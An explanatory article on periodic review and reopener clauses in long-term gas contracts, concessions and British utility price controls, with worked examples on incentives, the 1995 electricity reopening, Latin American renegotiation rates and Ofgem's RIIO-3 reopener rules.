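# Periodic review and reopener clauses in long-term regulated contracts and licences

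## What is a periodic review clause?

A periodic review clause is a term in a long contract, price settlement or licence that lets someone review the other terms on dates fixed in advance. A related clause, the reopener, allows a review before the arrangement ends, usually because something has changed. Such clauses appear in gas supply contracts, mining agreements, dam licences and the limits that regulators place on energy networks' earnings. A newer question is whether approvals of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, should include them.

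Suppose a gas producer and a power company sign a twenty-year supply contract. Contracts of this length are common because the producer needs long, steady revenue to finance its project, as the law firm DWF explained in *Gas Price Reviews* (2020). The power company agrees to pay for 50 million units of gas a year, whether or not it takes them. Its home market has no published gas price, so the two sides agree on a starting price of $10 a unit and link it to the price of crude oil, assuming that oil and gas prices will move together.

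At the start of year three, the assumption fails. Oil rises from $60 to $72 a barrel, which raises the contract price to $12, while new supplies lower the price of gas in the power company's own market to $8. The company pays $4 a unit more than the market price, or $200 million over the year. Neither party has breached the contract, which has seventeen years left.

These figures are illustrative, but the pattern occurs in real contracts. Ted Greeno and Caroline Kehoe, lawyers at Herbert Smith, describe it in a chapter on pricing disputes published by Globe Law and Business. After the 2008 downturn, oil prices stayed high while gas prices fell in many end markets, so oil-linked contracts stopped tracking the value of the gas. Sellers can lose just as easily. Reed Smith's *LNG market disruption raises stakes for contract price reviews* reported that Asian spot prices for liquefied natural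 gas (LNG) rose by as much as 80% after one conflict began. A seller with an old price formula would have lost that gain to its buyer.

### The terms

The contract in the example is a fixed-term settlement, which is a decision or agreement that sets prices or revenues for a stated number of years. Regulators also impose such settlements. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets what Britain's gas networks and high-voltage electricity networks may earn from April 2026 to March 2031. A limit like this on a monopoly utility is called a price control.

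A licence is an authority's permission to carry out an activity, usually for a set period and with conditions. A concession is a long-term contract in which a public body lets a company build or run a public service and charge for it. EU Monitor's examples include ports, airports, toll roads and waste disposal.

A periodic review becomes due on a set date, whether or not anything has changed. In a price control, it normally comes at the end of one term and sets the terms for the next. In a supply contract, it usually comes during the term. According to Mondaq's *The law of war*, an article on gas price reviews, the interval is often three to five years, and the party that asks for the review need not point to any event. Natural Gas World reports that European LNG contracts have routinely included price review clauses since the 1960s, but most Asian ones had none until the 1990s. People in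 the trade often call all of these clauses "price reopeners", including those triggered only by a date. The practical difference is whether a date is enough to start a review or the party must prove a change, and a single contract can provide for both.

Fixed terms and reviews serve conflicting purposes. A company that knows its revenue for five years can borrow against it, and if it keeps part of whatever it saves, it has a reason to look for savings. Ofgem gives both reasons for setting revenues at the outset. A company that expects the authority to take the savings away in year two will invest less readily, so economists care about regulatory commitment, the credibility of an authority's promise not to change terms to a company's loss after it has invested. But a forecast held for five years can be badly wrong. Ofgem accepts that when nobody can forecast a cost accurately, a sum fixed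 at the start may leave the company heavily underfunded or overfunded, and that customers suffer either way. Reviews correct such errors and let the parties respond to events, but Ofgem concedes that they also complicate the settlement and can delay investment while the regulator decides.

### What a reopener is not

*Indexation* adjusts a price by formula. In the example, the contract price is the initial price multiplied by the current oil price and divided by the oil price at the start: $10 × 72 ÷ 60 = $12. No one has to request or approve the adjustment. Some formulae follow oil less closely above and below stated price levels to soften extreme movements, but the price is still calculated automatically. The power company needs a reopener, which can replace the formula itself, because the formula is causing its problem.

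Ofgem chooses between these devices according to what it cannot forecast. If only prices are uncertain, it may index them. If quantities are uncertain but the cost per unit is stable, it may use a volume driver, which adjusts the allowance as the quantity of work changes. It uses a reopener when both are uncertain, or when the need for the work or its extent is still unclear.

*Cost pass-through* lets a company recover a cost from customers as it arises. If a tax on its pipes rises by £5 million, customers pay £5 million more, and no one has to judge whether the sum is reasonable. Because the company has no reason to economise, pass-through suits only costs it cannot influence. Ofgem limits it to spending entirely outside the company's control.

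*Force majeure* excuses a party that cannot perform. The International Chamber of Commerce's model clauses (ICC, 2020) define it as an event that prevents or impedes performance, was beyond the party's reasonable control, could not reasonably have been foreseen, and had effects the party could not reasonably have avoided. Their list of likely cases includes war and epidemic. While the obstacle lasts, the party need not perform and owes no damages. If it lasts more than 120 days, either side may end the contract. This does not help the power company, because nothing prevents it from paying $12.

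*Hardship* comes closer. It covers performance that is possible but has become ruinous, and it leads to new terms more often than to excusing a party from performing. *Chapter 6* of UNIDROIT's model rules for international commercial contracts allows a claim only where events have fundamentally altered the balance of the contract. The events must have happened, or become known, after signature and been beyond the control of the party making the claim. That party must not have assumed the risk of them or been reasonably able to take them into account. UNIDROIT (2016) keeps the same tests.

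The official commentary gives two examples that show how demanding the rules are. In the first, a supplier agrees to sell crude oil at a fixed price for five years, at a time of acute political tension in the region. Two years later war breaks out nearby and oil prices soar. The supplier must keep delivering at the old price because the rise was foreseeable. In the second, a company contracts to store waste for four years at a fixed price per ton, and after two years the government prescribes prices ten times higher. The company can claim hardship, but only for the remaining two years.

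The main advantage of a reopener over hardship is that it can cover a change that both sides thought quite likely when they signed. The two can still be similar. The ICC's hardship clause obliges the parties to negotiate new terms once one of them has proved its case, so it works much like a reopener with a very high threshold. Under the UNIDROIT rules, a party whose contract already adjusts the price automatically cannot normally demand renegotiation for hardship unless the event falls outside what the adjustment clause contemplated. For example, a builder whose price follows the cost of materials and labour gets nothing more when machinery becomes more expensive, but it can ask for talks when new safety regulations raise its costs.

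*Unplanned renegotiation* needs no clause, because two companies may change their contract whenever both want to. But the side that gains from the old terms has no duty to negotiate.

The law also restricts changes to public contracts, because a company could otherwise win a competition on one set of terms and then negotiate better ones in private. Under the EU (2014) concessions directive, a public body may change a concession by any amount without a new competition if the original documents contained clear, precise and unequivocal review clauses. Those clauses must state the scope of the possible changes and the conditions for making them, and they may not permit a change in the concession's overall nature. Without such a clause, the public body has narrower grounds for changes. It may respond to circumstances that a diligent authority could not have foreseen, but, outside certain listed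 activities, each change may add no more than 50% to the original value, which would be €100 million on a toll road worth €200 million. It may also make small changes, worth less than both 10% of the original value and a fixed monetary limit. A change that shifts the economic balance in the company's favour in a way that the original concession did not provide for will generally require a new competition.

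### The seven parts of a clause

Every review clause has to settle seven matters: the trigger, the materiality threshold, who can invoke the clause, the scope of review, the procedure, the terms that apply during the review, and the outcome if the parties cannot agree. Drafters often leave out one or two of these, and the parties later dispute the missing terms.

The trigger is the date, event or measured change that entitles someone to start a review. Asian LNG contracts commonly set a first review some years after the first delivery and further reviews every four or five years, according to Akin Gump's *Practical Guide to Asian LNG Price Review*. In the Globe Law and Business chapter, Greeno and Kehoe point out that the interval must be long enough to keep the price stable, but that a party may then be stuck with a bad price until the next date. Many contracts therefore add a "special"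 review for a change in circumstances and cap how many of these each side may request.

A materiality threshold is the minimum size that a change must reach. Drafters often use an adjective such as "significant" or "substantial", and some also require the change to have a lasting effect. Even when the threshold is a number, the parties can disagree over what to measure. *Esso v Electricity Supply Board*, an English case of 2004, concerned a fifteen-year gas contract. Esso, the seller, could give notice only if it was reasonably satisfied, in good faith, that one element of its price was 85% or less of a comparator, which was a market price for similar gas on similar terms. If the comparator was $10, for example, that element had to be $8.50 or less. Esso used the wrong comparator, and its notice was invalid.

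Standing to invoke is the right to start a review. The company, the authority, the other party or a third party may hold it. Most price review clauses give it to both sides, but one clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Contract adjustment Clause in Contracts*, a collection of contract wording, lets only the sellers request an adjustment, within twelve months of a "Price Control Event". The buyer has no matching right and carries the whole risk of a government price cap. Some gas contracts deny standing to a party that caused the market change, which is a sensible precaution where one side is a state company or dominates the market.

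The scope of review determines which terms may change, from one number in a formula to the whole agreement. A clause should also indicate how to work out the new term. A narrow scope protects the rest of the agreement, so a buyer can open a price review without also reopening the delivery volumes.

Gas contracts generally require a written notice that specifies the trigger, proposes a new formula and gives evidence for it. The parties then negotiate.

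Interim status means the terms that apply while the review is under way. Under the UNIDROIT Principles' hardship rules, a request to renegotiate does not in itself entitle a party to stop performing, because parties might otherwise abuse the remedy. The same rule suits most reopeners, but it gives whoever benefits from the old price a reason to prolong the talks, unless the new price applies from the date of the notice.

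The ICC offers three versions of its hardship clause for cases where the parties cannot agree. The first lets the party that invoked the clause terminate the contract. The second lets either party ask a judge or arbitrator to adapt or terminate the contract, and the third lets either party ask only for termination. Greeno and Kehoe report a frequent complaint that arbitrators without expertise in the gas trade set the price at a middle figure with no clear economic basis.

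A review clause that names no one to decide is little more than a duty to negotiate. A clause in a Welsh port case did provide for a decision. Tata Steel used a jetty at Port Talbot under a 25-year licence from Associated British Ports, which was a private owner's contractual permission rather than a licence from an authority. After 15 September 2007, the halfway date given in Stevens & Bolton's *Commercial contract re-negotiation clause is not void*, either side could demand new terms "in the event of any major physical or financial change in circumstances". Reed Smith's *Renegotiation clause in contract not void for uncertainty* (2017) reproduces the rest of the clause, which gave the parties six months to agree, after which the matter went to an arbitrator.

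Tata asked for a new fee. The port owner sought a court declaration that Tata had not validly triggered the clause, as A&O Shearman's *Renegotiation clause in long-term contract* (2017) recounts. The word "major" was vague, but the contract had named someone to decide what it meant. The judge found the provision certain enough to enforce and halted the court case so that the arbitration could proceed, according to Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules that arbitration clause is sufficiently certain* (2017).

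### A model clause

The clause below is for the gas contract in the example. "Market Price" means the average price of gas sold to power stations in the buyer's country.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A review may start (a) within three months after every fifth anniversary of the first delivery, or (b) at any other time, if a lasting change in the gas market has altered the value of the gas. |
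| Materiality threshold | A review under (b) may start only if the Contract Price has, on average over the past twelve months, stood more than 20% above or below the Market Price. |
| Standing to invoke | Either the Buyer or the Seller may start a review, but neither may start more than two under (b) during the term or rely on a change that it caused. |
| Scope of review | The review may change the Contract Price and its formula, so as to bring the price back towards the Market Price. It may not change the quantities or the length of the contract. |
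| Procedure | The party that wants a review shall send a written notice with its grounds, its evidence and a proposed formula. The parties shall then negotiate in good faith for six months. |
| Interim status | The parties shall go on delivering and paying at the old price. The new price applies from the date of the notice, and the party that owes the difference shall pay it within thirty days of the decision. |
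| No agreement | After six months either party may refer the matter to three arbitrators, who may set a new price or leave the old one in place. |

With this clause, the power company can act at the end of year three because the price it pays has been 50% above the market price for a year, well past the threshold. It sends a notice and keeps paying $12 a unit. If the parties agree on $9 after six months, the producer refunds $3 on each of the 25 million units delivered since the notice, a total of $75 million.

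Most of that result was due to the wording of the trigger. If the clause had contained only limb (a), the company would have waited two more years. A specimen clause in Natural Gas World allows no notice until ten full contract years have passed. Under that clause, the company would have paid the old price for another seven years, at a cost of $1.4 billion if the gap had stayed the same.

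## What does reopening a fixed price cost, and what does it save?

A long wait for a review would have been expensive for the power company in the gas example. Letting either side reopen the price at any time would have avoided that expense, but it would also have weakened the fixed price's incentive to cut costs. How much it weakens that incentive depends on the length of the term and the chance of a reopening.

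### How much of a saving the company keeps

Suppose an electricity distributor finds a way to cut its depot costs permanently by £10 million a year, just after its regulator has fixed its prices for five years. The company keeps the £10 million a year for those five years. The regulator then resets prices to match the company's actual costs, and customers get the saving through lower prices.

Money that arrives later is worth less today, because investors could earn a return on it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 6% a year, £106 next year is worth £100 now, and a saving of £10 million a year for ever is worth 10 ÷ 0.06, or £166.7 million. The company keeps the first five years of the saving, which are worth £42.1 million, or 25% of the total, and customers get the other 75%.

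In general, a permanent saving of S a year is worth S ÷ r, where r is the discount rate. The first T years of it are worth S × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) ÷ r. Dividing the value of those years by the value of the whole saving gives:

share kept = 1 − (1 + r)^−T

At 6%, an eight-year term raises the share to 37%.

This share determines which savings the company pursues. If reorganising the depots costs £35 million, the company gains £7.1 million and goes ahead. If it costs £50 million, the company would lose £7.9 million, so it doesn't reorganise them, even though the total saving is more than three times the cost.

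Now suppose that in each year there is a chance p that someone reopens the price and takes the saving away. The company still has its saving in year t with probability (1 − p)^t, and the formula becomes:

share kept = r × Σ ((1 − p) ÷ (1 + r))^t, summed over t = 1 to T

With p at 10%, the share the company keeps under a five-year term falls from 25% to about 19%, or £31.4 million. That is less than the £35 million cost of the reorganisation, so the risk of reopening leads the company to drop it, even if nobody would have reopened the price. The table gives the share kept for other terms and other risks, all at a 6% discount rate.

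| Length of term | No reopening | 5% chance a year | 10% chance a year | 20% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| 5 years | 25% | 22% | 19% | 14% |
| 8 years | 37% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| 10 years | 44% | 34% | 27% | 17% |

A 10% yearly chance of reopening almost exactly cancels the gain from lengthening the term from five years to eight. At 20%, lengthening it from five years to ten adds only about three percentage points. A regulator that promises a long term but tends to reopen the price under pressure gains little from the promise.

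These figures assume that the saving starts with the term, first pays out after a year and never shrinks. They also assume that the company bears the whole cost of achieving it, that a reopening is equally likely every year, and that any review, planned or not, takes the entire saving. Most real reopeners are milder. A clause that covers only the cost of flood defences does not affect the depot saving, so p should include only the reviews that could affect it.

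Regulators also let British water and telephone companies keep some of their excess profits when they first reset the companies' price caps, according to Guthrie's survey *Regulating Infrastructure* (2005, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2006).

Guthrie's own formula is more general because it lets the regulator pass on only part of a saving and reimburse part of what the company spent to achieve it. If the two proportions are equal, the company makes the right choice however short the term, because it gains whenever the saving is worth more than its cost. In the £50 million case, a regulator that took over both the saving and the cost after five years would leave the company with 25% of the £116.7 million net gain, about £29.5 million. But this works only for spending the regulator can see. Much cost cutting consists of managers' effort, such as pushing through an unpopular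 reorganisation, which does not appear in the accounts as an investment.

Fixed review dates also affect when companies make savings. With a five-year cycle, a company keeps the benefit of a saving for five years if it makes the saving just after a review, but for only one year if it makes it a year before the next. Under Guthrie's formula, with the same cycle and a 6% discount rate, a company does better to delay any project that comes up with less than about 3.9 years left, so only projects from the first fourteen months or so would go ahead immediately. Guthrie adds that the effect is minor where construction takes much longer than the cycle.

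Regulators don't seem to have chosen the usual interval between price reviews for its effects on incentives. *Good Regulatory Lags for Price Cap and Rolling Cap contracts* notes that most price caps around the world run for four or five years without any calculation of the best length, although Armstrong, Rees and Vickers (1991) studied that question in *Optimal regulatory lag under price cap regulation*. The best length also depends on how the regulator weighs the company's interests against customers'. Cowan, in *Price cap regulation*, explains that a pure price cap is best if the regulator weighs them equally. A regulator that cares more about customers will accept weaker incentives in order to pass on more of the gains.

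### Hold-up and the ratchet effect

Reopening can also threaten money that a company has already spent. Hold-up occurs when one side invests in something it cannot recover and the other side then worsens the terms. Suppose a company builds a £100 million pipeline that lasts indefinitely and costs £2 million a year to run. It needs revenue of £8 million a year to earn 6%. Once the pipe is in the ground, the company is better off running it than abandoning it at any revenue above £2 million. A regulator could cut the price to that level and save customers £6 million a year without losing the service.

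The company can foresee this, and Guthrie explains that it will not build the pipe if the regulator can make no promise at all. If the regulator can hold the price for five years but promises nothing afterwards, the company recovers only £25.3 million of its £100 million, the same 25% as before. Guthrie's model predicts that a company in this position will protect itself by delaying spending until after the next review and by building in small stages, even where one large project would be cheaper. The company will also prefer equipment that it could resell, and accept higher running costs to avoid sinking money.

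Governments can limit the danger by making it hard for themselves to break a promise. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many procedures could work satisfactorily as long as something restrained arbitrary administrative action. Guthrie describes three such restraints. Chile wrote its pricing formula into legislation, which its divided legislature could not easily change. In Britain a new government can change the law easily, so companies rely on contractual rights that independent courts uphold. American regulators must follow court precedents that entitle a utility to a fair return on the assets it uses to serve the public.

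The company can also threaten to stop investing. Guthrie points out that this threat is stronger in some industries than in others. Telephone companies had to keep building to meet rising demand, so regulators needed their goodwill. Electricity companies in eastern Europe after communism had less leverage, because industrial output had fallen and the region needed little new capacity.

Sometimes a regulator can promise not to review prices in exchange for investment. Vermont's regulator agreed to hold no price hearings from 1987 to 1991 if New England Telephone spent $284 million on modernising its network.

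Evidence from American power stations suggests that the stated reason for a tough decision affects how much it frightens investors. In the 1980s regulators refused to let utilities recover about $19 billion of construction costs, much of it for nuclear plants. Lyon and Mayo, whose study Guthrie reports, examined 132 electric utilities from 1970 to 1991. Companies that were refused recovery cut their investment. Other companies in the same state did so only if they also ran nuclear plants. If investors had concluded that regulators would no longer let utilities recover past spending, every utility in the state should have cut back. The results fit better with the view that companies saw the refusals as a penalty for imprudent projects.

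The ratchet effect gives a company a reason not to do well, because the regulator learns from good performance what the company can do and sets tighter terms next time. Suppose extra management effort costs a company £3 million a year and lowers its other costs by £5 million a year, but only while the effort continues. The regulator can see the lower costs but not the effort. For five years the company gains £2 million a year, which is worth £8.4 million. At the review, the regulator cuts the price by £5 million a year. The company would lose the full £5 million a year if it stopped the effort, so it continues and loses £3 million a year indefinitely. In today's money, it ends up about £29 million worse off than if it had never tried, although the effort saves more than it costs.

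British regulators tried to soften this effect. In 1994 Ofwat, the water regulator, set prices so that most companies' real returns would fall gradually over ten years from around 13% to between 6% and 7%. This "glide path" let companies keep part of their gains for longer, but customers had to wait longer to benefit.

Hold-up and the ratchet effect both seem to be reasons for longer terms and fewer reviews, but the parties cannot list every event that might matter over twenty years, and drafting terms for the unlikely ones costs more than it is worth. A court may also be unable to check the facts on which a term depends. Economists call contracts with these limits incomplete. Goldberg (1976), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, applied the idea to utilities and treated regulation itself as a long-term contract made collectively on customers' behalf. He argued that many of the faults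 economists found in regulation came from the activity being regulated, and that private parties making such a long contract would face the same difficulties.

Gaps appeared quickly under the price caps that Britain set for its electricity companies in 1990. According to *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (Littlechild, 2024), the Treasury had refused to accept an inflation forecast above 6% and had said that prices would not rise in real terms, but the caps followed actual inflation, which was 10.9%. Stephen Littlechild had proposed Britain's form of price cap in 1983 and was the country's electricity regulator from 1989 to 1998. He recalls that when he reset the caps in 1993, not even the companies knew how much more efficient they could become.

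### What a rigid price costs

A supplier can lose heavily when its costs rise faster than its price. Suppose it sells at £100 a unit, spends £92 a unit and must hold its price for five years while its costs rise by 3% a year. By the third year each unit costs £100.50, so the supplier loses money on every sale. If the price does not change, it must cut quality, borrow to cover the losses or fail. Customers of a failed monopoly cannot go elsewhere, so they or the taxpayer will probably pay for the rescue. *A Sequential Mechanism for Direct Price Regulation* explains why better management may not help. Beyond a certain rate of cost reduction, each further cut costs more to achieve than it saves, and inflation can exceed that rate.

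American utilities avoided this problem because they could ask for a review whenever they needed one. Guthrie reports that electric companies started 350 of the industry's 363 price reviews between 1948 and 1978, and state commissions started the other 13. The reviews were slow, averaging 261 days from request to new prices across 96 cases in the early 1980s. Even so, a utility whose costs were rising could eventually get a higher price.

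When in practice only the company starts reviews, it can keep its gains and pass most of its losses to customers. Suppose a project will save £6 million a year, which is worth £100 million at a 6% discount rate. It will cost either £60 million or £160 million, with equal probability. The average cost is £110 million, so the project wastes £10 million on average. If the cost is low, the company asks for nothing and gains £40 million. If it is high, the company asks for a review, and a year later its customers take over both the cost and the saving. The company then loses only £3.4 million. Its average gain is £18.3 million, so it builds a project that should not go ahead. Reviews on fixed dates remove this option, and a clause that lets either side call a review reduces its value.

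When a fixed price is too high, customers lose if it can't be changed. Britain's 1990 electricity caps let distribution charges rise by an average of 1.3% a year above inflation until March 1995. Littlechild's team later estimated that charges should have fallen by about 1.5% a year in real terms. Over five years, that difference compounds to about 15%. A UBS analyst estimated that the distribution companies' earnings grew by 64% in their first year, when investors had expected about 4% a year.

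Members of Parliament and consumer groups pressed Littlechild to step in early, but he refused. He said that intervening would call the whole system into question and raise the cost of capital, the return that investors require. He also expected that companies would then ask for higher prices whenever their costs rose. But the public did not accept the profits, and in 1997 a new government imposed a one-off windfall tax on all the privatised utilities. Parliament thus took part of the investors' gains even though Littlechild had refused to reopen the price, and it did so outside any procedure that the companies could have planned for.

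### The British reopening of 1995

When the first price caps were due to expire, Littlechild had to set new ones for the twelve regional companies that distributed electricity in England and Wales. On 11 August 1994 he proposed immediate cuts in distribution charges of 11%, 14% or 17%, depending on the company, followed by cuts of 2% a year after inflation for four years. He estimated the benefit to customers at more than £2.5 billion over five years, and all twelve companies accepted his proposals.

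Their share prices then rose by 8–10%, and newspapers took this as proof that Littlechild had been too lenient. He attributes the rise to investors having expected much worse terms. In April he had sent the companies a deliberately severe opening position, with initial cuts averaging 31%, and at least one company leaked details of it.

The settlement might still have held if Trafalgar House, a conglomerate, had not bid for Northern Electric, one of the smaller companies, in December 1994. To persuade its shareholders to refuse, Northern promised them a package worth £560 million on 17 February 1995. Less than five years earlier, the government had sold the whole company for about £300 million, according to the *Daily Telegraph*, which called on Littlechild to resign. The newspaper divided the money Northern was giving up by its number of customers and calculated that it had charged each of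 them £380 more than it needed to. This was at best a rough guide to overcharging, but it made the profits easy to understand.

On 7 March 1995 Littlechild announced that he would consider tightening the caps from April 1996, leaving the agreed prices in place for the first year. His legal ground was that he had to consider any representations before he changed the companies' licences. The Major Energy Users Council, which represented large customers, had submitted that the rising share prices and Northern's offer were new information. Littlechild admits that he had suggested the submission himself, as a "fig leaf".

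He had found no significant error in his calculations. He reopened the settlement because he thought public anger would force him to do so later, after the new caps had taken effect, and that this would do more damage. He was also under pressure from Michael Heseltine, the minister responsible for energy, who had told him that the decision was his, but that if he did nothing Heseltine would have to consider what to do himself. Another minister told Parliament the following week that the bid and Northern's defence had added substantially to public concern (Hansard, 1995).

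The announcement cut the value of electricity shares by £3.5 billion within hours, according to The Independent's *Power shares gain ahead of Offer review*. The regional companies' shares fell by 20%, and shares in the two large generating companies, which the review did not cover, fell by 10%. The government had finished selling £4 billion of generator shares the day before the announcement.

Four months later Littlechild set a further one-off cut of about 11% and raised the yearly cut from 2% to 3%. The Independent's *Still room for growth in electricities* reported that this was milder than investors had feared and that shares recovered some of the year's losses. For a company in the middle group, the August 1994 terms would have reduced charges by about 21% after inflation by the final year. The new terms reduced them by about 30%, if the 11% cut replaced the 2% cut due in the same year.

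Dnes and Seaton (1999) studied the episode by comparing the regional companies' share returns with those of the whole stock market from 1991 to 1995. Such event studies use the difference, called the abnormal return, to measure how investors judged the news. The companies had earned abnormal returns over the period, which Dnes and Seaton thought might show that the industry had some influence over its regulator. The regulator's actions in 1995 appeared to reduce those returns. Dnes and Seaton judged that, on balance, the system worked reasonably well.

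This evidence shows more about who gained and lost than about the harm to incentives. When share prices fall after a price cut, most of the fall is a transfer from shareholders to customers. The lasting cost would arise if investors, now expecting more surprises, demanded a higher return. On £1 billion of network assets, one extra percentage point would cost customers £10 million a year. A single day's fall in share prices does not distinguish this cost from the transfer. All twelve companies also received the same news on the same day, so the case is closer to one observation than to twelve.

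The companies disagreed about the harm. The chairman of Midlands Electricity said the decision had removed all confidence in the regulatory framework and that he could no longer carry out the company's planned measures. The chairman of Seeboard, another regional company, said the uncertainty was no greater than many businesses faced in competitive markets.

The case is also unusual because Littlechild acted just before the new caps took effect, so it shows the cost of reopening an agreed settlement rather than one that had run for years. The agreement set no trigger or threshold for reopening and no limit on what he could change. A company could not have estimated p in advance, since reopening depended on share prices, newspaper campaigns and a takeover bid that had nothing to do with its own costs. Littlechild now recommends more negotiation between companies and customers before prices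 are set, then continuing appraisal and quicker adjustment as conditions change.

### Concessions in Latin America

The best-known evidence on how often long contracts reopen comes from Guasch's World Bank study, *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004). Guasch collected nearly 1,000 contracts that Latin American governments awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000 for infrastructure such as roads, ports, airports and water systems, and counted how many were renegotiated. The table shows his findings alongside later figures for Latin America and the Caribbean.

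| Sector | Renegotiated, 2004 study | Renegotiated, later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 74.4% | 92% |
| Transport | 54.4% | 78% |
| Electricity | not given here | 41% |
| All sectors | 41% | 68% |

The 2004 sector figures come from *Renegotiations* (2014), a book chapter on public-private partnerships, which include concessions. The overall 41% comes from PPIAF's *Contract renegotiation and adaptation*, a legal guide that cites the World Bank's work. The later figures come from a presentation by Benitez, which credits them to Guasch's data as of 2012. The increase does not prove that contracts became less stable, because the older ones had had more time to be renegotiated.

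The timing of renegotiations is more revealing than the totals. According to the guide, they came within two years of the award, while Benitez gives an average of 3.1 years after signature. If unforeseeable events were the main cause, renegotiations should be spread over the life of the contracts, which often last for decades. The early timing suggests that many contracts were faulty from the beginning, or that the parties never expected to keep to them. A company that expects to renegotiate can win the competition with an unrealistic offer and ask for better terms once the government depends on it. Governments also have reasons to renegotiate, including hold-up. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006) covers renegotiations led by governments, following an earlier paper on those led by companies.

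By 2006 Chile had renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions awarded by its public works ministry between 1992 and 2005, according to *Renegotiations*. Benitez reports that many of the changes added new investment, and suggests that officials had not studied the projects enough beforehand and were also using concessions to get around limits on public spending. Renegotiation was more expensive in Mexico, where taxpayers had to pay more than $8 billion after the government renegotiated the contracts for highways it had privatised in the late 1980s.

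Frequent renegotiation also occurs outside Latin America. Benitez puts the rate for US highway contracts at 40% and lists India, Portugal and South Africa among the other countries where renegotiation is frequent. Within Latin America, Colombia renegotiated its road contracts seven times as often as Chile or Peru between 1993 and 2010. This kind of count can be high because one contract changed many times, so it differs from the share of contracts that changed at least once.

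These studies do not show that every renegotiation was harmful, since some changes corrected real mistakes. They also mostly describe bargaining between the parties, so they cannot show how contracts with clear triggers and limits would have performed. They do show that a contract with a fixed price on paper may be likely to be reopened in practice. If the average transport concession in Guasch's sample had been running for five years, the 54.4% renegotiation rate would imply a yearly chance of about 15%, compared with 10% in the depot example.

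The reopening in that example took away the company's savings, and a company that expects this has little reason to cut costs. Concession holders often ask for more money instead, which can weaken the incentive just as much, because a road company that expects the government to cover its overruns has little reason to avoid them.

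## How is a utility price control reopened before it ends?

A regulator can limit repeated renegotiation by deciding at the start which costs a company may ask it to reconsider, when the company may ask and how large the costs must be. Ofgem and Ofwat both set such rules for Britain's energy and water networks, but their thresholds differ widely.

In energy, reopening is now a routine part of paying for new infrastructure. Ofgem approved £28.7 billion of spending at the start of RIIO-3, out of about £90 billion that the networks may need by March 2031. The gap is widest for the high-voltage electricity grid, where it approved £10.7 billion, less than a sixth of the more than £70 billion that companies may need. Ofgem will release the rest during the term, as the need for each project and its cost become clearer.

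### From application to licence change

Under RIIO-3, a company that wants more money normally applies during one-week windows each April and October. Ofgem chose those months to avoid the busy period around July, when companies complete their yearly reports. Some reopeners have fewer windows. For example, companies can apply for the cost of protecting their sites against physical attack only in April 2028 and April 2030. Ofgem can open an extra window if circumstances change.

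Who can start a reopener depends on its type. Only Ofgem can start the reopener for new decarbonisation and environmental policy. SP Transmission, which owns the grid in southern Scotland, wanted companies to have the same right. Ofgem refused because it first wants to be satisfied that a policy change is certain, that its effect is large and that customers should pay for it. Another reopener transfers a project and its revenue to a company that can deliver it better. A company can apply for this at any time, but only with the other company's support. Ofgem can start it only after a recommendation from the National Energy System Operator, the public body that plans the system. Customers cannot start any of these reviews, but they can comment on Ofgem's proposals.

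The later steps are much the same for every reopener, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Re-opener Applications 2025 Final Determinations* (2025). The company discusses the project with Ofgem, submits its application and publishes it. Ofgem then assesses whether the work is necessary, whether the company has chosen the right option and what the work should cost an efficient company. It may ask further questions, but it does not treat them as a chance to repair a weak application. If information is missing, it can make its own assumptions.

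Ofgem publishes a draft decision and gives everyone at least 28 days to respond. It skipped that stage for applications about physical security because the details were sensitive, according to its *RIIO-2 Physical Security Re-opener Final Determinations 2025* (2025). After the final decision, it puts the new sum into effect either by issuing a direction under the existing licence or by changing the licence, which requires another consultation.

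The process takes most of a year. Companies that applied in January 2024 received final decisions that December. Until a decision, the old allowances apply, so a company that cannot wait must spend first and risk a refusal from Ofgem.

### How large the cost must be

The default materiality threshold depends on revenue and on how a company shares overspending with its customers. Ofgem multiplies the adjustment by the company's share of any overspend, and the result must exceed 0.5% of the average yearly revenue that it set at the start. If a company bears 25% of overspends and gets no allowance for a £20 million project, it loses £5 million and customers pay the other £15 million. The threshold measures that loss. It follows that:

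smallest qualifying project = 0.005 × yearly base revenue ÷ company's share of overspends

| Company | Yearly base revenue | Company's share | Smallest qualifying project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadent's London gas network | £630.1m | 50% | £6.3m |
| National Gas | £1,288.7m | 39% | £16.5m |
| Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission | £1,313.0m | 25% | £26.3m |
| National Grid Electricity Transmission | £2,658.2m | 25% | £53.2m |

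National Gas and Scottish Hydro have almost the same revenue, but a project must be about 60% larger at Scottish Hydro to reopen the price control, because customers bear more of that company's overspending.

Ofgem applies the threshold to its own estimate of the efficient cost, so a small difference in that estimate can decide whether the allowance changes. Suppose Scottish Hydro asks for £30 million and Ofgem thinks £25 million is enough. A quarter of £25 million is £6.25 million, just short of the £6.6 million required, so the allowance does not change. If the company still spends £25 million, it loses £6.25 million. Had Ofgem put the efficient cost at £27 million, the company would have qualified and could have recovered the whole sum.

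Several companies asked Ofgem to let them combine small projects to reach the threshold, since five £20 million projects would cost Scottish Hydro £25 million without any of them qualifying. Others wanted to halve the threshold to 0.25% of revenue. Ofgem rejected both proposals, saying that companies should manage some risk and that cost sharing already covers part of it. Accumulated costs are a reasonable concern, but if companies could combine all their projects, a threshold of this size would exclude very little.

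### Volume drivers and spending pots

Ofgem uses simpler mechanisms than reopeners where it can. One is the volume driver, which pays for work such as connecting new customers to the grid. If the allowance were £50,000 a connection and a company had to make 200 more connections than forecast, it would receive another £10 million without applying. Ofgem prefers this because the company gets the money at once. A reopener is slower, but it lets Ofgem examine a proposal once better information is available.

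A use-it-or-lose-it allowance is a capped pot of money for a stated purpose. The company spends it as needs arise and returns whatever is left. The RIIO-3 price control gives each gas network company a pot worth 0.5% of its initial spending allowance for early design work and small decarbonisation projects. Cadent's four networks have a total of £36.4 million. Ofgem limits each project to £2.5 million because some projects will fail and it wants to spread that risk.

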